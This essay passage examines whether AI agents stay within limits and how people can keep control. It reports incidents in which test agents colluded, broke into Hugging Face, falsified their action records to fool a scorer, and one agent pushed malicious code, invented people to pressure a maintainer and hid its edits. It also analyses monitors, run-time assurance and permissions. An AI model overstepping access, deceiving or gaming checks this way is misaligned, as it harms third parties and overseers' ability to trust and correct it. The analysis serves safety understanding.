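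The right policy still depends partly on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making powerful models widely available could protect society against a concentration of power if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. Limiting what an agent can do is safer under either forecast. For example, a hospital is safer if its booking agent can't access prescriptions, whatever the agent understands by "patient".

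## Whether AI agents stay within their instructions

A limit on what an agent may do keeps people in charge only if the agent obeys it or something else enforces it. If the tool view is right, an AI system will do what people direct it to do, apart from ordinary mistakes. In July 2026, agents in two sets of cybersecurity tests went well beyond what anyone had asked of them. The testers wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the results are also the best evidence so far on whether agents follow their instructions.

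### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code known as a flag. The instructions named the weakness the agent had to use and warned that any other approach would fail. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products because it wanted to know what the models could do.

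METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cyber filters switched off. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning.

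Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents worked out a shortcut to the flags within hours, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days trying to make the shortcut look like a proper solution, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited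 helping other agents. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so they could have got full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

### The British tests and a shelved model

Later that month, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

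| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so.

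AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. The 21% in the table therefore describes one model on difficult tasks, under conditions the public doesn't get. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

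In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a company can still hold back a valuable product, though it doesn't explain why the model exceeded its scope.

### Three explanations

An agent may overstep a limit because its concept of "authorised" or "test" differs from people's, so it doesn't classify the action as out of bounds. It may instead classify the action as people would, but give the limit too little weight compared with finishing the task. Or people may have set the task badly, by leaving out the limit or making the task impossible within it.

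These causes can produce the same behaviour, but in different circumstances. Suppose training has led an agent to act as if it gained 100 points for finishing a task and lost 20 for overstepping a limit it recognises. If it stays within the limit, it has a 50% chance of finishing a solvable task and no chance of finishing an impossible one. If it oversteps, it has a 60% chance of finishing either.

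| Task | Stay within the limit | Overstep a limit it recognises | Overstep a limit it doesn't recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Impossible | 0 | 40 | 60 |

An agent that recognises the limit will respect it on the solvable task and break it on the impossible one. If developers tested it only on solvable tasks, they would conclude it was obedient. An agent that doesn't recognise the limit will break it on both.

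The remedies differ too. Raising the penalty for overstepping from 20 points to 70 would stop only the agent that recognises the limit, because the other doesn't take the penalty into account. Removing impossible tasks would also stop the agent that recognises the limit, until someone accidentally gave it another one. If bad task-setting were the whole explanation, agents with clear limits and solvable tasks would stay within their limits.

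An agent may cross a limit because it has a different concept of what the limit covers or because it gives the limit too little weight. The most direct way to tell which is to check whether the agent can state the limit correctly before or while it crosses it. An agent with a different concept would describe the action as permitted or not raise the question, while one that gives the limit too little weight could describe the action as forbidden and take it anyway. An explanation given afterwards is less useful because it may be as inaccurate as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers. The test doesn't work in the same way if nobody gave the agent a limit.

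### What the agents wrote about the limit

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed this test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

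METR's later evidence contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. The agents' plans also make little sense unless they could tell a proper solution from an improper one. They described an agent that had seen its flag through the shortcut as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. Some agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in small trials, which METR found in about 7% of the records. They were nearly always trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

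The agents were wrong about the scorer, but that doesn't show that their concepts differed from human ones. Alice, in the earlier example, knew what a lock was even though she wrongly thought the building was locked.

This evidence favours the explanation that the agents gave the limit too little weight. OpenAI's account of their training suggests how this could have happened. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software package but copied the original instead. It wondered in writing whether this was allowed, decided that it was, and received a high reward.

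An agent's break-in directly supports the argument from concepts only if it results from a difference between the agent's concepts and people's. If the agent understands "authorised" as people do and ignores it, better translation between human and machine concepts won't prevent the next break-in. A burglar, for example, knows what trespassing is and can tell his own house from other people's as well as his neighbours can, but he breaks in anyway. One could object that sharing a concept includes drawing the same main conclusions from it, and that the main conclusion from "unauthorised" is "don't". But that would imply that the burglar lacks the concept of trespassing, which seems odd.

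The Hugging Face records contain one sign of a mismatch. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. METR thinks this agent probably took part in the break-in, which most people would consider much worse than sending a polite email. The agents may have shared the human concept of "out of scope" but ranked violations differently, or training may have given them a firmer rule about contacting people than about attacking servers.

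METR's evidence also has weaknesses. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A search for agents that mention a limit will also miss any that never recognised there was one. Breaking into another company is a clear violation, so the agents' correct statements about it don't show that they would agree with people in unusual cases.

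The AISI incident is harder to interpret. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and calls the evidence so far mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it may have understood deception but been mistaken about what belonged to the test. Its edits to its earlier activity suggest that it could predict what people would object to, but it might also have hidden its actions if it thought the test was a game.

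Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the AISI incident "genie behavior". The comparison fits this incident better than the one at Hugging Face. A genie exploits what a wish leaves out, and AISI's instructions left out any rule about real people. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had a written rule about how to solve the task and worked hard to get around it.

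### Human error or a fault in the agents

Defenders of the tool view can explain both incidents as human error that people later contained. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the institute as the attacker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Experts who spoke to Scientific American also criticised OpenAI for isolating the test poorly, though one said he didn't know the details.

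The safeguards that OpenAI had relaxed might well have made a difference. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgment after the fact, but METR also thinks the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The damage that Hugging Face disclosed was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of discovering the problem.

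This reading explains how people could have prevented the incidents better than it explains why the agents behaved as they did. All the models at AISI worked under similarly permissive conditions, yet Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and five other models never did. Unless the faulty prompts fell mostly on Mythos 5, the model itself affected how often agents overstepped. In some runs, an agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went beyond them.

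Containment was also slow. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and one of its teams noticed some of this activity in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into related problems, and its repairs incidentally erased the messages. The agents were communicating again by 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Many of the attacking agents had already stopped on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

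The opposing reading is that these agents acquired purposes that nobody gave them, and that people lost control. The claim about purposes has some support. People had set the goal of passing the test, but nobody had asked the agents to help one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to do so. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. If so, the purpose was an unintended result of what people did. Proponents of the tool view can still say that AI has only the purposes people give it if they include accidental results of training, but that claim then offers little reassurance.

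CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agents also showed almost none of the resistance that an organisation can expect from its employees. METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. It found between three and six that considered alerting a person, but none did.

The claim that people lost control is harder to defend. They lost control of particular agents for a time, but they could still end the runs, and OpenAI locked away the main model. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly, and here it was neither. The agents were trying to get a good grade, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. The incidents show that agents can knowingly disregard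 their instructions on a large scale, but not whether people could stop more capable agents as easily.

The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies and had called for companies to investigate the motives behind them and how training produced them. But METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the evidence on those points comes mostly from OpenAI.

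### What "weakly plausible" means

Incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave because they attract attention when something has gone wrong. Experiments can vary one condition at a time. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible".

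Three of the researchers rated each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient on each of three questions: whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly doubtful ratings made the evidence "weakly plausible" if it supported the property and "weakly implausible" if it counted against it. Evidence was "highly plausible" only if it supported the property and the study was rated reasonable on most of the questions. The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

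| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a system is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation, or pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, or acting and planning independently | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
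| Situational awareness, or knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication, or copying itself without help | Speculative |

"Weakly plausible" therefore means that the evidence points towards a risk but comes from studies with serious limitations, not that the risk is small. Uuk and colleagues did not calculate how likely the eight properties are to occur together, so the overall verdict only summarises the separate ones. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, but the evidence was still rated no higher than "weakly plausible".

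No study gave good evidence that its findings would carry over to real use. The July incidents provide some, since the agents acted on real companies and people, although they were still taking tests. Good evidence of this kind may never be available for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible researcher can't, for example, release a model onto the internet to see whether it copies itself.

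The studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, and at least one verdict, the one against situational awareness, already looks dated. The agents at OpenAI read about their own test and planned around how they expected it to score them, which is hard to reconcile with that verdict even if they misunderstood the scorer. The assessment also gives little support to the argument from concepts, because the evidence for goal misgeneralisation, the property closest to a mismatch in concepts, was among the most limited.

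Uuk and colleagues also left out passive loss of control and concentrated on systems that seek power and resist correction. Their conclusion therefore doesn't apply to cases such as a hospital that lays off its triage nurses because the software seems to work.

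## Keeping control without shared concepts

OpenAI's agents broke a written rule, so telling an agent about a limit is not enough, and something outside the agent has to enforce it. Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because they also have to protect machines from tired pilots and from software too complicated to check. They use run-time assurance, in which a simple program checks each of a controller's actions before the machine carries it out.

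*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a student pilot who fainted over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled the plane up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system, which had no concept of a pilot, only had to predict where the plane was going and whether it would hit the ground.

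### The monitor, the safe set and the backup

Run-time assurance works the same way if the controller is a neural network that nobody can interpret. In each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor uses a simple model of the machine to predict the state that the action would lead to.
3. If that state lies in the safe set, the machine carries out the action unchanged.
4. If it doesn't, a backup controller that engineers have already proved safe acts instead.

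The safe set contains the states that engineers have declared acceptable, stated in measurable quantities. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C_S, and u_act = u_b otherwise

Here x is the current state, u_des is the action the learned controller proposes, and φ(x, u_des) is the predicted next state. C_S is the safe set, u_b is the backup's action, and u_act is the action the machine actually takes.

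Suppose a learned controller cools a server room that must never get hotter than 30°C. It acts every five minutes, and without cooling the room would warm by 2°C in that time. The backup is a set of ordinary chillers that take five minutes to start and then cool the room by 1°C every five minutes. The room may warm by 2°C while they start, so the safe set is every temperature up to 28°C.

| Temperature now | Cooling the controller proposes | Predicted temperature | In the safe set? | What happens |
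|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26°C | 1°C | 27°C | Yes | The action passes |
| 27°C | 1°C | 28°C | Yes | The action passes |
| 28°C | 1°C | 29°C | No | The chillers start, and the room peaks at 30°C |

The chillers then run until the room is back at 28°C, and the learned controller takes over again.

A monitor that only checked for 30°C would intervene too late. It would let the room reach 30°C and reject the next action, but the room would warm to 32°C while the chillers started. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't broken the rule against hitting walls, but it is certain to. If a car can brake at rate a, a distance d from the wall is safe only at speeds v for which

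v² ≤ 2ad

At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs at least 40 metres.

The engineers' proof has to cover only the monitor, the model and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the learned controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they replace the controller. Testing alone could not give them the same confidence. In commercial aviation, regulators call a failure extremely improbable if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying day and night.

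The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If a broken fan lets the room warm by 3°C while the chillers start, a room at 28°C will reach 31°C even though the rule was followed correctly. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst plausible warming, which would lower the threshold to 27°C and use more electricity, but they can't allow for a fault that nobody thought of. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance should add to people's confidence in a controller rather than replace the need for it.

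### Networks that keep aircraft apart

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the learned controller itself. The best-known attempt involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn away from other aircraft. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too big for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, they trained 45 small neural networks, together taking up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

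Each network takes in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means carry on. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations that fell between the ones they had tested.

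*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking whole ranges of inputs at once. The method searches for an input that breaks a rule, and if it can show that no such input exists, the rule holds everywhere in the range. It relies on the fact that each unit in these networks passes on its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with one unit turns a distance d into the output max(0, d − 5), and engineers want to check that the output never exceeds 3 when d is at most 7. The output exceeds 3 only if d is more than 8, so no input in the range breaks the rule.

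Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, each either on or off, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Often it needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

| Rule | Networks where it held | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 41 | 4 ran out of time |
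| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 1 | 35 broke the rule |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | None |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (four rules, one network each) | All 4 | None |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 1 ran out of time |
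| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 broke the rule |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The remaining failure was a real error that simulations had also found, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

These proofs don't depend on what any part of a network represents, so they would hold however strangely the network sorted encounters. But Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which would also require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice. They used rounded arithmetic to save time, so their results fall slightly short of strict proof.

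The networks were an early prototype, and the standard the industry adopted for the unmanned system in 2020 kept the tables. Researchers still use the networks to test verification software. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. But the method sometimes failed even on the 300-unit networks, and checking the first rule in the table took more than four days of computing. Nobody can yet check a large language model in this way, and it would be hard to say which rule to check.

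### Cooling a data centre

In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Operators decided whether to follow the recommendations. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. The operators found checking the recommendations too much work and asked whether the system could act by itself.

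*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that directly controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that uses the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. It discards actions it isn't confident about and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. A separate control system at the data centre checks the instructions again before carrying them out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

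Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, which gave up some possible savings. By Google's own figures, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when the system started and around 30% better nine months later. In winter the system learned to make the water colder than usual, which surprised an operator. He didn't need to have anticipated this, because the water still had to stay within the limits.

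Gasparik and colleagues planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported savings of about 9% and 13% from a related system at two commercial buildings, which were smaller than the savings at Google. Gao had by then left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial plants.

### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that uses magnetic fields to keep plasma, an extremely hot gas, away from its walls. Engineers normally design a separate controller for each feature of the plasma, such as its position and current. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these controllers with one neural network.

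The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second. It learned entirely in a simulator, then controlled the real machine without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma, then handed control to the network, which held the plasma in several shapes specified by the researchers. In one experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

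No person could approve 10,000 actions a second, so the researchers had to put their requirements into the design. They stated the goals as measurable shapes, positions and currents. In training, they ended a simulated run with a penalty if it went beyond operating limits. This made the network less likely to approach those limits, but a penalty in a simulator is a weaker safeguard than a monitor that blocks the action, because it can't guarantee that the network will stay within limits on the real machine. The experiment was acceptable mainly because a failure would have had minor consequences. Each plasma lasted a few seconds at most, in a research machine where experiments often end early.

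DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that they had made control of the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate. In October 2025 the company announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a larger tokamak under construction. No power station uses such a controller, because no fusion power stations exist yet.

### What regulators and security agencies advise

Aviation regulators have not yet settled how to approve learned software for the most dangerous functions. They usually trace every line of a program to a written requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that this does not work for a neural network, because nobody can trace thousands of weights to a requirement, and concludes that existing software guidance is inadequate for such systems.

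For now, the FAA's approach is to start where mistakes matter least, such as in small drones and experimental aircraft, and to approve more critical uses as experience grows. It also distinguishes software that stops learning before it flies from software that keeps learning in the air. Developers can test the first kind and must have each new version assessed. The FAA treats the second kind as a research problem because such software could pass its tests and later learn something that makes it less safe.

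The roadmap is also an official statement of the tool view. In it, the FAA tells developers to "treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", and avoids speaking of trust in AI. Under the roadmap, the designer is responsible unless the law provides otherwise. The FAA's practical reason for the tool view is that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would.

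Europe is further along with detailed rules, but they are still proposals. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into four levels, from software that only processes information to systems that act with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to particular parts of aviation. Draft guidance published in June 2026 covers the most automated level. According to EASA, it also covers reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for the tokamak.

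Under the European approach, a developer must declare the conditions in which a system will operate and show that it works there, including in abnormal and borderline cases. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic. For example, a nurse who has found the software right 199 times out of 200 may not notice when it is wrong.

Research on the hardest cases continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report on work between 2021 and 2024, assesses run-time assurance among other methods. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) sets out how one might argue that an AI system is safe enough for level A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Its test case is a system for lining an aircraft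 up with a runway.

Power stations, dams and factories run on operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The main guidance on using AI there is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with eight partner agencies in December 2025. It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Such models mostly belong in the business offices, where they can work on data copied from the plant. Smaller predictive models can run closer to the machines, for example to spot early signs of a fault.

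CISA and its partners advise operators to set safe operating bounds, limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and return the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. They also want staff to keep their manual skills and check the AI against other sensors or their own senses. This approach resembles run-time assurance with a person added, but the guidance is voluntary.

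### Where measurement runs out

A thermometer can measure temperature without any model of what matters to people, and engineers can catch a faulty one by installing three and comparing their readings. But no sensor directly measures whether something is a pedestrian. A camera records light, and a learned network classifies what the image shows. A monitor that enforces the rule "never drive towards a pedestrian" therefore has to identify pedestrians using the kind of system it is supposed to guard against.

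Suppose engineers prove that a car will stop for every pedestrian its software detects, but the software misses one in 10,000. The proof doesn't cover the pedestrians the software misses, so the overall risk depends almost entirely on how often detection fails.

Engineers can avoid some of this by writing the rule in terms of distance. A monitor that keeps the car from hitting anything solid doesn't have to identify the object, and such a rule might have saved Elaine Herzberg. But a radar echo can come from a person or from a drinks can, and a car that brakes hard for both will cause collisions behind it, so the monitor still has to tell them apart. It also has to predict where the object will go. If it allows for anyone on the pavement stepping out at any moment, the car will hardly move in a busy street.

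"Harm" is difficult for another reason. The mismatch is in the specification, which people write, so better sensors wouldn't help much. A hospital can forbid its software to exceed a certain dose of a drug, since a dose is a number. But it can't put "don't harm the patient" into a monitor without first choosing measurements to stand for harm, and it would probably choose pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The toddler who swallowed a battery would stay inside that safe set until it was too late.

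Whether an action is authorised depends on what someone agreed to and would have agreed to if asked. A computer can check whether an account has permission to open a file, but not whether the person who granted the permission meant it for this purpose.

Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup. A car can usually stop, and an aircraft can circle while its operators decide what to do. A full emergency department has no equivalent. If the monitor rejects the software's ranking, staff still have to see somebody first, and every order leaves some patients waiting.

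### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers should seek this kind of assurance for AI in general. Their approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the server room, the model would be the equation for how the room warms, the specification would be the limit of 30°C, and the proof would be the argument that the chillers can always start in time.

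The world model only has to include future effects that bear on the specification, but it must include all of them and, where possible, err on the side of caution. This is manageable for a room with a thermometer, but the familiar difficulty returns with a hospital's decision to send patients home.

Suppose the hospital allows a discharge only if the verifier shows that the chance of serious harm within a week is below 1 in 1,000. Its world model includes a patient's readings but not whether anyone is at home. The verifier calculates a risk of 1 in 2,000 for the confused man who lives alone, and approves his discharge. The proof is valid, but the model omits the fact that he lives alone, which is what puts him in danger. Suppose instead that the modellers know home life matters but have no records of it, so they assume the worst for everyone. The verifier now calculates a risk of 1 in 25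 for every patient and approves no discharges. This is safer than wrongly sending the man home, but it makes the system useless, and the hospital would soon look for a way around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several specifications at once. A hospital unsure how to define "harm" could write five definitions and permit only what is acceptable under all of them. This helps if one of the five is close to what people mean. The method that worked out Alice's taste in coffee has the same limitation. It succeeded because the researchers had put the right explanation on the list.

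Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded a programme, led by Dalrymple, to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems in this way. Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about the symbols in a model, and that models of the physical world are far too crude to support the strongest guarantees supporters hope for. This objection is fair for proofs about epidemics or economies, but weaker for proofs about software, where the model can be nearly exact. For example, a verifier can prove that a program never writes outside one folder, because the operating system defines what counts as a folder.

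Guaranteed safe AI still faces the problem of concepts, but the concepts that matter would be in a written specification and a model that people can read and argue about, instead of in a network's weights. A nurse who read the hospital's model might notice that it had no entry for who is at home, which she could never have learned by looking at the weights. This advantage would shrink if AI systems also wrote the models and used terms that people couldn't follow.

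### Permissions and undo buttons for agents

An open-ended agent has no single reading, such as a temperature, to keep within bounds, but it works through software, which can enforce some limits exactly. Under least privilege, the hospital's booking agent might be able to order taxis of up to $60, only to addresses in the patient's record and only from one approved company. These permissions serve as a safe set for the agent's digital actions. The spending limit holds however the agent interprets "authorised", because the payment system compares the fare with $60 and refuses anything higher.

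An agent without internet access can't attack another company, whatever it concludes about its task. In July 2026, neither OpenAI nor the UK's AI Security Institute had a working limit of this kind on its agents' internet access.

But a permission is only as secure as the software that enforces it. If a firewall has a hole, the engineers' model of what the agent can reach is wrong, just as the cooling model is wrong when a fan breaks. Unlike a broken fan, a capable agent under pressure to finish a task might search for more faults.

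Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read medical records and send email can leak the records. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, too many for anyone to review. Designers can rule out the dangerous pairs they know about, for example by giving one agent access to the records and the email account to another agent that never sees the records.

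Making the agent's actions reversible provides a backup. If the agent moves deleted files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, people can restore a file deleted by mistake. If a payment waits 24 hours before it goes out, someone can cancel it. This protects people even from mistakes that nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden actions can't do. But somebody has to notice in time. If nobody notices the deletion for six weeks, the file is gone. Some things can't be undone at all, such as a stranger reading an email sent to them by mistake, or the death of a patient who was wrongly sent home.

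These limits hinder agents most in the work where they would be most useful. An agent that does AI research has to run code, use large amounts of computing power and change models, and it produces another system that may later act without the same limits. Its developers can restore an earlier copy of the model, but they can't tell from a list of permissions whether the new one is safe to use.

### What people can delegate on this basis today

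A system is a good candidate for control by an AI that does not share human concepts if its limits are defined by quantities that sensors or software can check, engineers can predict its next state well, and a proven backup can take over in time. Several consequential systems meet these conditions, and others partly meet them.

| System | Can people state the limits in measurable terms? | Is there a safe fallback? | Delegation without shared concepts |
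|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and similar industrial processes | Yes | Conventional controls | Yes |
| Avoiding a crash into the ground | Yes | Level the wings and pull up | Yes |
| Power grids | Mostly, as voltage, frequency and load | Yes locally, but a local shutdown can spread | For local functions; people should approve wider changes |
| Self-driving cars | For speed and distance, but not for who is in the road | Usually, by stopping | Only in part, because recognition has to earn trust from its record |
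| Agents with narrow permissions | Yes, for accounts, files and spending | Yes, if people can undo the actions in time | For reversible tasks |
| Hospital triage and discharge | For doses and readings, but not for who needs help | A doctor or nurse, if one is free | No |
| Agents that do AI research | For computing power and access, but not for what the new model will do | Earlier models, until people rely on the new one | No |

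A "no" in the last column means that a monitor and a backup aren't enough to justify fully delegating the task to AI. People could still use AI for the task, but they would need other grounds, such as evidence that the system sorts unusual cases as they do or a person who still makes the decision.

The table also applies more to parts of systems than to whole ones. Today a hospital can let a learned controller run its ventilation and limit the doses its pumps deliver, while a nurse decides which child to see first. Much of the practical work is dividing a job so that the machine gets the parts whose limits can be stated as numbers. This division becomes harder to maintain as the software gets better at the other parts, because the nurse's part costs the hospital the most.
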